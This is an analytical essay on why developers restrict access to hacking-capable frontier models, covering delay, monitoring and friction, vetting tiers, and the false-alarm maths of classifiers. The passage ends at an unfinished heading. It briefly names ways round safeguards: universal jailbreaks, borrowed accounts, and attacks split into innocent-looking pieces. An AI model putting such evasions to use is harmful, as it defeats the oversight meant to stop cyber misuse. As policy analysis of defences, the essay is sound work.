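# Delay, monitoring and friction as reasons for restricting access to the most capable AI models

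## What is being restricted, and the three reasons given

A frontier model is one of the most capable AI models at a given date. For most of the 2020s, developers sold each new frontier model to anyone who would pay. Since April 2026, two leading American developers, Anthropic and OpenAI, have limited several of their strongest models, or those models' strongest functions, to customers they had chosen or checked. In June, the US government became involved in choosing those customers. Restricted access means any arrangement that withholds a model, or some of its abilities, from the public.

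The main worry is hacking, because the newest models can find unknown flaws in widely used software and write the programs that exploit them. Developers and their supporters defend restriction on three grounds: it buys time to prepare, it keeps use where the developer can monitor it, and it makes misuse enough trouble to deter some people. Critics reply that no developer will keep a given level of capability to itself for years this way, and that trying to do so keeps good tools from the people who defend networks. Developers also restrict help with biology and chemistry, but most of the evidence so far concerns software.

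### How people reach a model

A language model is a very large file of numbers, called parameters or weights, plus the software that runs it. Control of the model depends mostly on who holds the file.

Some developers publish their model's weights, making it an open-weight model. Anyone can then download it, run it on private or rented hardware and retrain it, for instance to stop it from refusing dangerous requests. The developer sees none of this and cannot recall the copies. If the developer learns a month later that the model has a dangerous ability, it can do little beyond withholding its next model.

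OpenAI and Anthropic keep the weights of their frontier models private and sell only access to the models. Customers of such a closed model type into a chat window or send requests from a program through an API (an interface for software), and every request passes through systems the developer controls. The developer can therefore install safeguards after release, meaning measures that refuse, block, reroute or flag harmful requests. In its September post *Path to Astra*, OpenAI described several layers of them: refusals trained into the model, classifiers that screen the traffic, later searches for misuse, and more cautious treatment of accounts that look risky. A developer can also suspend a customer, quickly tighten the rules or switch a model off for everyone. This control is incomplete, because thieves might copy the weights and a rival can train its own model on a closed model's answers,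 which is called distillation.

Vetted access adds a check on who the customer is and what the customer wants the model for. The developer keeps all the powers it has over a public closed model, but approved users meet fewer refusals. Anthropic measured how much difference this makes with Claude Opus 5.5, a model on public sale. According to Help Net Security's *Anthropic loosens Claude’s cyber restrictions for verified defenders* (2026), the company gave it ten challenges, each a cyber operation in several stages, and let it try each one five times. Under the public safeguards all 50 attempts stopped at the first prompt. Under the settings for approved defensive teams, 46 ran into a block at some point and four succeeded. Under the settings for professional attack-testers nothing blocked the model, and it completed 34. So the same model succeeded in 0, 8 or 68 per cent of attempts, depending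 on the customer's clearance. (A benchmark is not an attacker who rephrases and tries again, so the zero describes the default setting better than it describes what a patient misuser could get.)

### Why one skill serves attack and defence

A vulnerability is a mistake in software that lets an outsider crash it, read its data or run commands on it. An exploit is the input or program that takes advantage of the mistake, and a patch is the correction. Attackers and maintainers both start by finding the vulnerability, and their work differs only after that, when attackers write an exploit and maintainers write a patch.

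Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview, for example, found a 27-year-old bug in OpenBSD, an operating system known for its security. In *Anthropic’s Project Glasswing—restricting Claude Mythos to security researchers—sounds necessary to me*, the programmer Willison (2026) quotes the Anthropic researcher Nicholas Carlini as saying that a couple of pieces of data could crash any OpenBSD server. Anthropic told the maintainers, who fixed the bug, and Willison found what seems to be the fix, dated 25 March, in the public code. If somebody else had found the bug first, they could have used it to crash the firewalls and routers that run OpenBSD.

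Defenders write exploits as well as search for flaws, so a rule that allowed only the searching would restrict them too. A working exploit proves that a flaw matters, which helps when maintainers such as Daniel Stenberg, who runs the curl project, already spend hours a day on incoming reports. NDTV's *OpenAI Launches GPT-6 Cyber With 'Critical' Cybersecurity Rating* reports OpenAI's claim that GPT-6 Cyber, a model it trained for security research, helped develop working exploits for 948 vulnerabilities in the Linux kernel, 588 of them previously unknown, and that the company sent maintainers 304 critical findings with proposed patches. An intruder could develop exploits in the same way without reporting the flaws or proposing patches.

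A flaw also remains dangerous after a patch is released, because attackers can study the patch to learn where the flaw was, and a machine stays exposed until its owner installs the fix. OpenAI tested its newer GPT-6.2 Astra on flaws in the Chrome browser and its V8 engine that had become public between June and August 2026. Infobae's *OpenAI lanzó GPT-6.2 y limitó su ayuda en ciberseguridad* (2026) reports that the model got its own code to run in 53.5 per cent of attempts, against 31.5 per cent for GPT-6 Astra, released in September.

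All this makes it hard to tell legitimate requests from harmful ones by their wording. A penetration tester and a criminal can ask for the same exploit in the same words, and the conversation doesn't show which of them has permission to attack the server. Anthropic's *Expanding the Cyber Verification Program* (2026) calls cybersecurity "inherently dual use" and gives this as the reason that the company's public models block most cyber work and that defenders who need more must show who they are.

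### Access decisions from April to December 2026

On 7 April Anthropic announced Mythos Preview but declined to release it publicly. More than 40 organisations got access, eleven of them as partners in Project Glasswing, an effort to repair critical software before attackers have comparable tools. Axios' *Anthropic holds Mythos model due to hacking risks* reports that Logan Graham, who leads Anthropic's team for testing dangerous capabilities, expected other companies to match the model in six to 18 months. Anthropic said it wanted to offer models of this class widely once it had safeguards that could detect and block their most dangerous outputs.

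OpenAI followed a week later with GPT-5.4-Cyber, which it had trained to refuse fewer requests. It offered the model to the highest tiers of its vetting scheme. The Standard reported that the scheme already covered thousands of individual defenders and hundreds of teams. OpenAI said it aimed to admit as many legitimate defenders as possible, using checks that software could largely carry out.

In June, Anthropic unveiled two models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5, and within days took both offline to comply with a US government directive that barred foreign nationals from using them. On 26 June, OpenAI opened a preview of GPT-5.6 Sol to roughly 20 customers whom the Trump administration had approved. The same day, according to AsiaOne's *OpenAI and Anthropic limit new AI models to Trump-approved customers* (2026), the government let Mythos 5 return for a small group of defenders and infrastructure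 providers. Fable 5, which Anthropic had presented as the safer of the two, stayed offline then, but its successor, Fable 5.1, was on general sale by October.

Axios' *OpenAI gives cyber defenders a less-restricted new model* (2026) reports that OpenAI delayed its next model, GPT-6 Astra, in August and days later offered vetted defenders a more permissive version of GPT-5.6 Sol. On 1 September OpenAI rated Astra "Critical" for cybersecurity, the first time any model had received that rating under its internal risk policy. *OpenAI to limit access to Astra's most powerful cyber tools* (Fried, 2026) quotes an OpenAI executive as saying the rating means that Astra can find unknown flaws and develop exploits across many well-protected systems "without a person guiding each step". OpenAI nevertheless began releasing Astra on 3 September, first to organisations in its vetting programme, Daybreak,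 with paying ChatGPT customers and software developers to follow within days. It kept back only the most advanced cyber functions, for a small group of testers.

Anthropic merged Glasswing with an older verification scheme on 6 October to form one programme with three tiers. Anthropic and the US government jointly vet members of the top tier, according to CNA's *Anthropic opens its most powerful AI models to more security teams*. OpenAI released GPT-6 Cyber on 5 November to selected customers in Daybreak Red, its tier for advanced security work.

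OpenAI then released GPT-6.2 Astra and the lighter GPT-6.2 Sol on 17 November, the day it published its *GPT-6.2 System Card* (2026). It rates both models Critical for cybersecurity, and both are open to subscribers of ChatGPT's main paid plans and to anyone who pays for the API. Because access is this broad, the default restrictions are stricter. Infobae reports that OpenAI admits the new refusals hinder some legitimate research, and that the models are less useful than GPT-6 Astra even for permitted security tasks. At launch, OpenAI planned to reduce the refusals only for a smaller group with separate approval under Daybreak Red. According to system card passages reproduced in *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, by the blogger thezvi, approval covers one domain and use, monitoring continues, and the riskiest kinds of help stay restricted even for approved users.

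PYMNTS's *OpenAI Unlocks Cyber Power as Google Slashes AI Costs* was harsher, saying that OpenAI had put on general sale roughly what it had restricted to vetted security teams two weeks earlier. This is plausible as a description of the underlying model, since OpenAI called the two models its most capable releases for cybersecurity. But it leaves out the refusals, which also apply to a criminal who buys GPT-6.2 Astra. How much protection they give depends on how hard they are to bypass. OpenAI's early tests found both models easier to trick into breaking their rules than GPT-6 Astra, and the company adjusted the refusal limits in response.

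At the start of December, OpenAI announced GPT-6.2 Cyber for Amazon's cloud platform, where approved customers can already use GPT-6 Cyber, the Russian technology site iXBT reported in *OpenAI анонсировала GPT-6.2 Cyber и выделяет $25 млн на киберзащиту* (2026).

What developers restrict has therefore changed since April. They still reserve some models entirely for vetted users, including Anthropic's Mythos line and OpenAI's Cyber line. But the public can now buy a general model with a Critical rating, and OpenAI restricts how they use it.

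### Delay, monitoring and friction

In April, Anthropic's main reason for strict limits was delay, which would give defenders a head start. When OpenAI expanded Daybreak in August, it also wrote about equipping trusted defenders before attackers deploy such tools at scale. This head start, or preparation window, is the time between a capability's first restricted use and the point when anyone can use it without safeguards. The policy researcher Helen Toner calls it an adaptation buffer. Its length depends largely on the lag, which is how long open-weight models take to match the measured capability of closed models.

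The monitoring argument concerns where misuse happens. A developer that hosts the model can notice an attack in preparation and cut the user off, and this argument would apply even if defenders had nothing left to repair. Friction gets less space in company announcements. The claim is only that refusals, identity checks and waiting lists take effort to get past, and that some would-be attackers will not make that effort.

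| Reason | What restriction is meant to change | Whom it is aimed at | What it needs in order to work | What defeats it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Delay | The date on which anyone can use the capability without safeguards | All attackers, by way of the defenders who prepare for them | A long enough lag; defenders who have access and use the time | An early rival or open-weight release; stolen weights; patches that nobody installs |
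| Monitoring | The place where misuse happens | Misusers who still depend on a closed model | Records, good detection and the will to act on it | A switch to a model nobody watches; borrowed or stolen accounts; harmful work in innocent-looking pieces |
| Friction | The effort that misuse takes | Opportunists | Many misusers who give up easily; obstacles on every easy route | An equally easy substitute; a ready-made tool that someone else shares |

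An opportunist, in the last row, is someone who would misuse a model if it were easy but gives up if it is difficult. A determined actor has the skill, money or motive to look for another route when one is blocked. Switching to another model, tool or method in this way is called substitution. The two kinds of actor differ more in persistence than in talent, so a clever person can be an opportunist about a target they don't care much about.

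Money separates the two groups less than one might expect. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests frontier models, tested GPT-6.2 Astra on a simulated company network with strong defences. Help Net Security's *AI models crack AISI’s hardened cyber range* reports that, with its safeguards off, the model took control in all 12 runs, at a median cost of $168. A real break-in would be harder, because the network had no human defenders and a configuration error let the model start further inside than AISI had intended. Still, many people could afford $168. Mathur's *OpenAI GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve hardest cybersecurity simulation* quotes a passage in which AISI counts safeguards and monitoring among the remaining barriers, along with the work of getting into a network and staying ahead of its security staff. If models take over more of that work, preventing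 attacks will depend more on the barriers that developers build.

Determined actors do not always avoid closed models. Axios notes that China used Anthropic's models to automate a spying campaign against 30 organisations. A state with other options may still choose a closed model because it is the best tool available, and monitoring might then catch it even though friction would not have stopped it.

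The three reasons can also fail separately. Peter Haigh, a deputy technology chief at Britain's National Cyber Security Centre, cites AISI reporting of a lag of four to six months and expects open models with Astra's cyber abilities during 2027. When such a model appears, monitoring will fail for misusers who switch to it, because OpenAI can no longer see what they do. Delay may still have succeeded if maintainers have fixed the worst flaws by then and owners have installed the fixes. If they have not, even a two-year lag would achieve nothing.

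GPT-6.2 Astra is nearly the opposite case. If PYMNTS is right about the two weeks, restriction provided almost no delay before a comparable model went on sale, but Astra's users still meet refusals and OpenAI can still monitor for misuse. A company can also vet customers without later reviewing records of their use. Anthropic normally requires customers in its verification programme to let it retain data so that it can look for misuse. For now, it exempts some organisations that already had approval to use its top models with no retention, though it still vets them.

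Friction can remain even after a model's weights are released. A model that needs expensive hardware and some skill to set up will still deter casual misusers, though its developer cannot see how it is used. This deterrent lasts until one determined actor sells access to the model as a cheap service.

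## The case from delay: restriction buys time to prepare

People who defend restriction as a way to buy time accept that a dangerous capability will eventually reach everyone. They claim only that restriction delays this, and that defenders can use the delay to prepare. Anthropic followed this reasoning with Mythos Preview, but Toner explains it most fully in *Nonproliferation is the wrong approach to AI misuse*.

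Toner accepts most of her opponents' concerns. AI is getting better at coding and scientific research, and at some point this could make it much easier to hack critical infrastructure or release a new pathogen. Some people would try, society can't yet reliably stop them, and a single success could kill thousands or millions. But she disagrees with the proposed remedy of nonproliferation, a term from nuclear arms control that here means keeping the capability away from dangerous people indefinitely. She thinks a serious attempt at this would fail and would take away a good deal of freedom.

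Her reason is that training the best model gets more expensive every year, because developers keep using more computing power, while the cost of matching a given level of performance falls quickly once somebody has reached it. Policy can therefore have either a frontier target or a fixed-capability target. A frontier target covers whichever systems are most advanced at the time. Only a few companies with enormous computing clusters can build those, so a government can find them. A fixed-capability target covers one particular ability, such as helping a novice hack the US power grid, in any model that has it. Misuse is a problem of fixed capabilities. If a 2026 model can break into a power grid, the existence of more advanced models in 2028 does not make that grid safer, and by then many more people may be able to run a model as good as the old one.

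Toner asks readers to imagine that the amount of uranium needed for a small nuclear weapon kept shrinking. At first, inspectors could watch large stocks and enrichment plants. Eventually they would have to watch anyone with a big enough plot of land, because ordinary soil contains traces of uranium. Their controls would become more intrusive while achieving less. Nuclear technology did not develop like that, but with AI, she writes, a task that needs a world-class cluster often runs on a high-end gaming chip a couple of years later.

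Governments and developers can postpone access but can't prevent it, so they should spend the interval on defence. Toner's adaptation buffer starts when experts can clearly forecast what a model will be able to do, which is somewhat before the model's first restricted use. Developers can lengthen the buffer by keeping new models private for a while, which she supports. Researchers can also lengthen it, without restricting anyone, by making better forecasts so that it starts sooner, for instance through trials that measure how much a model helps people with the steps of making a bioweapon.

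### How quickly a fixed capability gets cheaper

Pilz, Heim and Brown (2023) model the economics behind this in *Increased Compute Efficiency and the Diffusion of AI Capabilities*. An investment of i dollars buys b = f_h(i) computing operations, where f_h depends on the price of hardware. Those operations produce a model with performance p = f_a(b), where f_a depends on how good the training methods are, so p = f_a(f_h(i)). Chips get cheaper and methods improve, so the same investment produces a model with higher performance each year.

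The investment needed to reach a given performance p therefore falls, so more people can afford it, which Pilz and colleagues call the access effect. The performance achieved with a given investment i also rises, which they call the performance effect. They illustrate both with three actors: a company that spends heavily to lead the field, a firm with a moderate budget, and an individual. The leading company gets some new "Capability X" first, then the moderate firm, then the individual. By the time the individual has it, the leader has something much better. The leader can therefore keep its advantage even as each capability it once had to itself spreads.

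Their historical figures suggest how fast training costs fall. Training an image classifier to 93 per cent accuracy on a standard test cost over $1,000 in 2017 and $5 in 2021, a fall of nearly fourfold a year. In 2022 the company Mosaic claimed to match OpenAI's GPT-3 for a tenth of what it had cost two years before, a fall of a little over threefold a year. Chips for AI doubled in performance per dollar about every two years, and better methods halved the computation needed for image classification every nine months. Together, those two rates cut costs about 3.6-fold a year. The figures are old and mostly about recognising images, so threefold a year is only a reasonable starting assumption.

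A capability that costs $100 million to train, about the upper end of what GPT-4 reportedly cost, would cost $1 million after 4.2 years if costs fell threefold a year, or after 2.6 years if they fell sixfold. In general, the time is the logarithm of the ratio between the starting and final costs, divided by the logarithm of the factor by which costs fall each year.

| Cost at which another developer can afford to train it | Time if costs fall threefold a year | Time if costs fall sixfold a year |
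|---|---|---|
| $50 million | 7.6 months | 4.6 months |
| $10 million | 2.1 years | 1.3 years |
| $1 million | 4.2 years | 2.6 years |

The preparation window can be shorter than the time in the bottom row, because a misuser doesn't need to train a model if somebody else releases the weights. The window closes when the first developer willing to release them can afford the training. A developer with $50 million could afford it within months, and one with the full $100 million wouldn't have to wait for costs to fall.

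Distillation shortens the window further, and so does theft, because a thief who copies the weights pays nothing for training. Secrecy lengthens the window, because costs fall more slowly for everyone else if the best methods stay inside a few companies. Pilz and colleagues point out that OpenAI described GPT-2's design and methods in 2019 but published almost nothing of the kind about GPT-4 in 2023. Large training runs also require skilled engineers, so money alone is not enough.

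The performance effect gives defenders some advantage, since the leading company can always use a better model than the one that has just become common. Pilz and colleagues suggest the company could find software flaws before attackers exploit them with weaker models. But the advantage depends on the field. Even a very good protein model may not find a cure for a toxin that somebody designed with a slightly worse one. The advantage also shrinks if models approach the point where extra performance no longer helps with the task. Toner includes defence by better models in her strategy, but most of the measures she lists don't involve a frontier model.

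### Short delay or longer control

Toner was replying to *Superintelligence Strategy*, in which Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang (2025) argue that governments should keep dangerous AI from terrorists and small pariah states, much as they do with fissile material. They propose three kinds of control. Governments would track advanced AI chips and stop smuggling. Companies would protect their model weights from well-funded terrorist groups, though the three consider it unrealistic to protect them from a superpower. Developers would build safeguards into their models and verify their customers' identities, so that a virologist with a legitimate need could get help that an anonymous account could not. They also want an international agreement against releasing the weights of any model as good as an expert virologist.

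Their best argument against relying on a short delay is that some defenders can't adapt quickly. Critical infrastructure often runs software that nobody has patched for years or even decades. The operator may be unable to stop the machines, the software's developer may have gone out of business, or other equipment may only work with the old version. A year's head start does little for a water plant in that position. They make an exception for frequently updated software, such as the Chrome browser. In biology, they expect cures to lag behind new pathogens. They conclude that the capability should not spread where attackers have this sort of lasting advantage.

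This is a serious objection, but falling costs make longer control harder. Hendrycks and colleagues note that the amount of computation used explains most of the difference in performance between models, and infer that controls on chips would greatly limit rogue actors. That is convincing for the frontier, but the number of chips needed for a fixed capability keeps shrinking. If infrastructure needs ten years to adapt and costs fall threefold a year, a capability that costs $100 million at the start costs about $1,700 by the end. This extrapolation is only a rough illustration of the difficulty a regulator would face. Toner thinks export controls can affect who builds clusters of several hundred thousand chips, but are useless against someone with eight chips in a basement.

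The two sides are closer than Toner's title suggests. She reads the strategy paper as a call for indefinite control, and the paper sets no end date. But Hendrycks and colleagues also write that nonproliferation is "not a permanent solution" and gives policymakers time to strengthen infrastructure and stockpile protective equipment, which is nearly her own argument. She also reports that many other supporters of nonproliferation, when pressed, want open releases delayed by a year or two. The two sides still disagree about what to do if time runs out and the water plant hasn't changed its software. Toner would put the effort into the plant from the start, because she expects control of access to weaken whatever anybody decides.

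### Project Glasswing

Anthropic's programme for Mythos Preview is the clearest attempt so far to apply the argument. The launch announcement, Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026), names the eleven partners: Amazon Web Services, Apple, Broadcom, Cisco, CrowdStrike, Google, JPMorganChase, the Linux Foundation, Microsoft, NVIDIA and Palo Alto Networks. Over 40 other organisations that build or maintain critical software also got access. Choosing these organisations makes sense if time is short, since one fix by Microsoft or the Linux developers can protect millions of other people's machines.

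Members were to use the model to find and fix weaknesses in their own systems and in open-source software, whose code anyone can read and reuse. Anthropic committed up to $100 million in usage credits, after which members would pay $25 per million tokens (fragments of text) sent to the model and $125 per million it produced. The company also donated $4 million to open-source security: $2.5 million to Alpha-Omega and OpenSSF through the Linux Foundation, and $1.5 million to the Apache Software Foundation. Members agreed to share what they learned as far as they could, and Anthropic promised a public report within 90 days.

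The announcement gave no date for the window to close. In June, Anthropic wrote in *Expanding Project Glasswing* (2026) that it expected many other developers to have models of the same class within 6 to 12 months, and that they might release them without safeguards against misuse. The Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, a think tank, had already estimated in *Mythos and the Evolving Cyber Landscape* that Chinese models were about seven months behind American ones, so it expected adversaries to reach Mythos's level by November 2026 or sooner.

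In the June post, Anthropic added about 150 organisations in more than 15 countries, including suppliers of power, water, healthcare and communications. It estimated that a major attack on most partners' code could affect more than 100 million people. The expansion partly addressed a complaint from IAPS researchers that the original list seemed to leave out makers of industrial control equipment such as Siemens, Rockwell and Schneider Electric. The researchers also couldn't tell how much of the $100 million would reach open-source maintainers, because Anthropic had not named all the members.

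By June, Glasswing's members had found more than 10,000 serious flaws. Anthropic said that checking, reporting and patching them had become the slow part of the work, so it would gradually move its support there. It also said that hundreds of thousands of organisations, researchers and maintainers would probably need the most advanced cyber tools, while Glasswing then had about 200 members. A programme of that size can repair software that many others depend on, but it can't train every hospital's staff or install every hospital's updates.

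Anthropic also needed time to develop its own safeguards. In April it planned to try new ones on a less dangerous Opus model first. In June it wrote that neither it nor, to its knowledge, any other developer yet had safeguards strong enough for general release. This use of delay doesn't depend on outside defenders. If the safeguards work by the time of general release, people who want to misuse the model will get a weaker tool than they would have had in April, at least until a comparable model appears without safeguards.

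### Two gains from delay

Supporters of delay often conflate two benefits. Delay prevents harm while the restriction lasts, whether or not anyone prepares, because misusers don't yet have the capability. It can also reduce harm after the restriction ends, but only if people use the time to improve defences.

Suppose, for illustration, that general access to a hacking model would cause $100 million of damage a month with current defences. A nine-month restriction avoids $900 million of damage even if nobody patches anything. If defenders also use those months to cut later damage to $60 million a month, they save $40 million every month after the restriction ends, and in just under two years those savings exceed the first $900 million. Preparation therefore matters most when its results last. The OpenBSD bug, for instance, stays fixed once owners install the update. New code will contain new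 flaws, and the next model may find old ones that this model missed, so defenders will need to use the next delay to prepare as well.

The example treats harm as a steady flow. That fits ransomware gangs, who would otherwise have been attacking throughout the nine months, but not a group that wants to release a pathogen once and is prepared to wait. Delay only postpones that group's attack, unless the police catch the group in the meantime or it gives up. Nearly all the value of delay against such a group therefore has to come from better defences.

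The benefit from better defences is also smaller than it first looks. If Anthropic had released Mythos Preview to everyone in April, maintainers would have had it too, along with a strong reason to hurry. Restriction deserves credit only for the repairs that would otherwise have come too late. It lets maintainers search their code before attackers can, which is a large advantage for a company that controls its own software and can send a fix to every user, but a small one for an operator that patches rarely. IAPS cites a 2024 survey of 150 organisations that run industrial equipment, in which only 15 per cent applied patches monthly or more often. Nearly half named a shortage of staff or expertise as an obstacle, and nearly half named fear of downtime.

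Defenders need more time to prepare for biological threats than for cyberattacks. According to Lawfare, companies such as Mozilla and Palo Alto Networks may have needed only a few weeks to use Mythos on their own products, whereas vaccines, resilient infrastructure and stockpiles take far longer to prepare. Toner's suggestions show the same difference, though she says she is an expert in neither field and offers them as a sketch. For cybersecurity, she proposes teaching infrastructure operators about the coming threats, building the newest models into widely used defensive software, and planning how an economy would recover from a major attack. For biology, she proposes screening orders for synthetic DNA, developing vaccines and antivirals that work against many pathogens, storing protective equipment, and expanding disease monitoring. Screening could begin fairly soon, but a universal flu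 vaccine could easily take longer to develop than any AI company's lead over another would last.

Toner thought the window to prepare for one biological danger had already opened. OpenAI had written, in discussing its Deep Research system, that its models were close to meaningfully helping novices create known biological threats. Toner considered that forecast clear enough to start work, without waiting for a model that could provide such help.

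Toner acknowledges that this may not be enough. A new technique could suddenly make publicly available models much better at hacking, leaving no period of restricted access in which to prepare. Infrastructure operators may be extremely hard to reform. And if AI advances so fast that several new kinds of misuse emerge within a few years, alongside economic disruption, international conflict and the danger of losing control of AI systems, she writes, "I don't particularly like our chances." She would still rather use whatever time there is than try to restrict access indefinitely.

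## The case from monitoring: use stays where it can be seen and stopped

Unlike delay, monitoring relies on control that a developer keeps only while it hosts its own model. The developer can check identities, screen requests, log what users ask and what the model answers, and suspend customers. Classifiers, which are separate AI systems that look for signs of misuse, can flag accounts for staff to examine. Engineers can repair a safeguard after somebody finds a way round it.

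These powers depend on one another. A ban achieves little without an identity check, because the attacker can open a new account five minutes later. Engineers repairing a safeguard need logs that show how the attacker got past it. A classifier that sees one request at a time will miss an attack split into harmless-looking pieces.

### Structured access

Shevlane (2022) named this idea in *Structured Access*, when the main example was GPT-3, a text generator that OpenAI offered to approved users through an API. AI researchers were then debating which models, code and data to publish. Shevlane thought that question too narrow, because a trained model is both information that people can copy and a tool that they can use, and a developer can let people use the model without giving them a copy.

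Withholding information works well enough for facts, such as how many warheads a country owns, but badly for know-how, because a user who knows enough to do useful things with a technology usually knows enough to do harmful ones. Shevlane's example is DialoGPT, a chatbot from Microsoft researchers who worried about its offensive replies. They published the model without the last piece of code needed to produce text. Users couldn't run the model without that code, but those who found a replacement online could use it however they liked. Anyone who receives the information can also pass it on.

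Structured access combines two sets of controls. Use controls govern who may use the model and for what. A developer can build them into the software, by training the model to refuse certain requests, or into its procedures, by vetting users and enforcing rules. Modification and reproduction controls stop people from removing those limits, for instance by retraining the model or training a copy on its answers. Shevlane preferred models hosted in the cloud because both sets are hard to enforce on somebody else's computer. OpenAI already sorted uses of GPT-3 into generally safe, forbidden and judged case by case, and it could block customers who broke the rules. Shevlane also proposed separate tiers for different kinds of user.

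Shevlane expected critics to say that this gives developers too much power. He replied in part that governments or independent bodies could set the rules for access, and that open release lets each user use a model but gives them no say in how others use it. Neither point does much to answer the objection while developers still write most of the rules.

### The vetting programmes

OpenAI launched its scheme, Trusted Access for Cyber, in February 2026 with automated identity checks. In April it added tiers for people willing to prove more about themselves, according to PYMNTS's *OpenAI Expands Cybersecurity Program Before Deploying New Models*. The scheme is now called Daybreak Access and has two tiers, Blue and Red. Individuals must pass a government ID check and a know-your-customer check. Since 1 September they have also had to log in with a hardware-backed passkey, as Biometric Update's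 *OpenAI requires hardware-backed passkeys for trusted cyber access* reports. Without the passkey, someone who stole a vetted user's password could use that user's access.

Anthropic's *Cyber Verification Program* sets out similar checks for its three tiers. An individual shows a passport or other photo ID and may have to take a live selfie. An organisation supplies its business registration number. For the Red Team tier, it must also attest that it runs background checks, controls its staff's devices and restricts outgoing network traffic. A small testing firm without a recognised accreditation needs at least two certified testers and recent evidence of its work, such as a client reference.

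| Tier | Who can apply | What approval allows | Data retention |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI Daybreak Blue | Individuals, organisations, governments | Fewer refusals on GPT-5.6 Sol, GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna, but not on the GPT-6.2 models | A separate matter from approval; no zero retention by default |
| OpenAI Daybreak Red | Organisations | Fewer refusals on GPT-6 Astra and the GPT-6.2 models too; GPT-6 Cyber needs further approval | As for Blue; zero retention with GPT-6 Cyber needs extra automated monitoring |
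| Anthropic Defense | Individuals and organisations | Incident response, malware analysis, checking vulnerabilities | Compulsory, with exemptions for some organisations |
| Anthropic Red Team | Organisations, up to 75 users each | Authorised attacks and exploit development | As for Defense |
| Anthropic Specialized | Organisations, up to 25 users each | Authorised attacks on critical systems such as power grids | As for Defense |

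OpenAI and Anthropic both try to stop approved customers from passing their access on. OpenAI forbids resale and any use of Daybreak in a product that serves outside customers. Anthropic lets a security firm use Claude for a client after a separate approval, if the client never prompts the model and gets only finished work that the firm's staff have reviewed. If clients could prompt the model, Anthropic would be monitoring the firm's account without knowing who was using it.

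LeMagIT's *Cybersécurité et IA* (2026) describes security specialists in Anthropic's programme as accepting closer surveillance in return for Claude without its filters. This exaggerates what users get in the lowest tier, Defense Access, where safeguards still interrupted 46 of Anthropic's 50 test attempts. Help Net Security reports that even in the Red Team tier, Anthropic blocks some actions as they happen, including deploying ransomware.

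The description fits Mythos Preview better. *Section 3*, an online summary of the cyber chapter in that model's system card, lists three classes of activity that Anthropic's classifiers looked for. These were prohibited use, which has almost no innocent purpose, such as developing a computer worm; high-risk dual use, such as writing exploits; and common dual use, such as looking for vulnerabilities. Because only trusted defenders had the model, the classifiers blocked none of these uses. For models on general release, Anthropic planned to block the prohibited uses and most of the high-risk ones.

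Attackers who are monitored but not blocked carry on and leave more evidence, whereas a refusal would alert them to rephrase the request or go elsewhere. But the attack may be over before anybody reads that evidence. Monitoring without blocking therefore suits customers who have given their real names and have something to lose.

### Fable and Mythos

Since June, Anthropic has offered public and restricted versions of the same model, which shows how far a developer can vary access without changing the model itself. Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5* (2026) describes the two as one underlying model, sold at the same price with different safeguards. When Fable's classifiers detect a request about cybersecurity, biology or chemistry, or an attempt at distillation, an older and weaker model, Claude Opus 4.8, answers instead, and the user gets a notice. Anthropic lifted the cyber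 safeguards for Mythos 5 customers in Project Glasswing. For approved biologists, it planned to lift the biology and chemistry safeguards but keep the cyber ones. It has kept the arrangement, and on 9 November it added Fable 5.2, on general sale, and Mythos 5.2, for approved partners, to its list of models that need extra safeguards.

In early tests of Fable 5's safeguards, Anthropic offered outsiders a reward for finding a universal jailbreak, a method that makes a model behave as if it had no safeguards. They found none in over 1,000 hours of testing, though AISI made progress towards one in a brief trial. Anthropic thinks it is probably impossible to prevent every universal jailbreak, so it aims to make the remaining ones slow and costly enough that its monitoring can detect them before anybody uses them at scale.

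Monitors need records to examine. Starting with Fable 5 and Mythos 5, Anthropic required business customers to let it keep prompts and answers for 30 days. Many had previously used zero data retention, under which the developer stores neither. Anthropic's *Data retention practices for Covered Models* explains that some attackers send hundreds of slight variations of a prompt in the hope that one will work, and that a spying or extortion campaign may become visible only across many requests. The retention rule in Anthropic's vetting programme serves the same purpose. An earlier application form, *Cyber Use Case*, also excluded organisations with zero retention, but lacked the exemptions that now exist.

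OpenAI's position is looser. According to Botcrawl, OpenAI warned in April that customers with zero retention might get only limited access to its more permissive cyber models, because it can see less of how they use them. OpenAI's current guide to Daybreak doesn't give a retention period. Customers must arrange zero retention separately, and to use it with GPT-6 Cyber they must also set up Private Safety Processing, OpenAI's system for monitoring data that its staff can't read.

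### False alarms

The number of users matters because few of them are malicious and classifiers make mistakes. Suppose a service has a million accounts, of which 100 are malicious, and its classifier flags 90 per cent of the malicious accounts and 1 per cent of the innocent ones. It will flag 90 malicious accounts and 9,999 innocent ones, so fewer than one in a hundred flags will be correct.

If b is the malicious share of accounts, d the detection rate and f the false-alarm rate, the share of flagged accounts that are malicious is db / (db + f(1 − b)). When b is tiny, most flags are false alarms. In this example, perfect detection would raise the malicious share of flagged accounts only from 0.9 to 1 per cent, while a tenfold cut in the false-alarm rate would raise it to about 8 per cent.

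If a reviewer needs half an hour for each flag, 10,089 flags take about 5,000 hours to review. Among 5,000 vetted accounts, the same false-alarm rate would produce about 50 flags, which one person could review in 25 hours.

With only 5,000 vetted accounts, staff can look at every flag, knowing the customer's name, employer and declared work. Vetting doesn't make a flag more likely to be real, though. If attackers were as rare among the vetted accounts as among the public, the 5,000 would contain half an attacker on average, and more than 99 per cent of the flags would still be false. Good vetting should make attackers even rarer, and so the share of false flags even higher.

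The 1 per cent false-positive rate is probably too low for security specialists, whose ordinary work looks like an attack. A classifier that wrongly flagged 20 per cent of them would produce about 1,000 flags, or 500 hours of reading. Sorting flags by severity would help, because reviewers could start with those about computer worms and leave routine searches for vulnerabilities until later.

A large public service can also filter its flags in stages. If a second classifier rechecked the 10,089 flags and kept 90 per cent of the real ones but only 1 per cent of the false ones, 181 flags would remain, 81 of them for attackers. This assumes that the two classifiers' mistakes are unrelated, which often won't be true. Still, the calculation supports vetting the users who face the fewest refusals more than it supports keeping a safeguarded model from the public.

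Anthropic reports that Fable 5's safeguards trigger in fewer than 5 per cent of sessions. That figure can't be used as the false-alarm rate here, because it counts sessions instead of accounts and includes correct triggers as well as mistakes. A mistaken trigger also has a different effect, since the user gets a weaker answer and no member of staff has to read anything.

### Admitting more users

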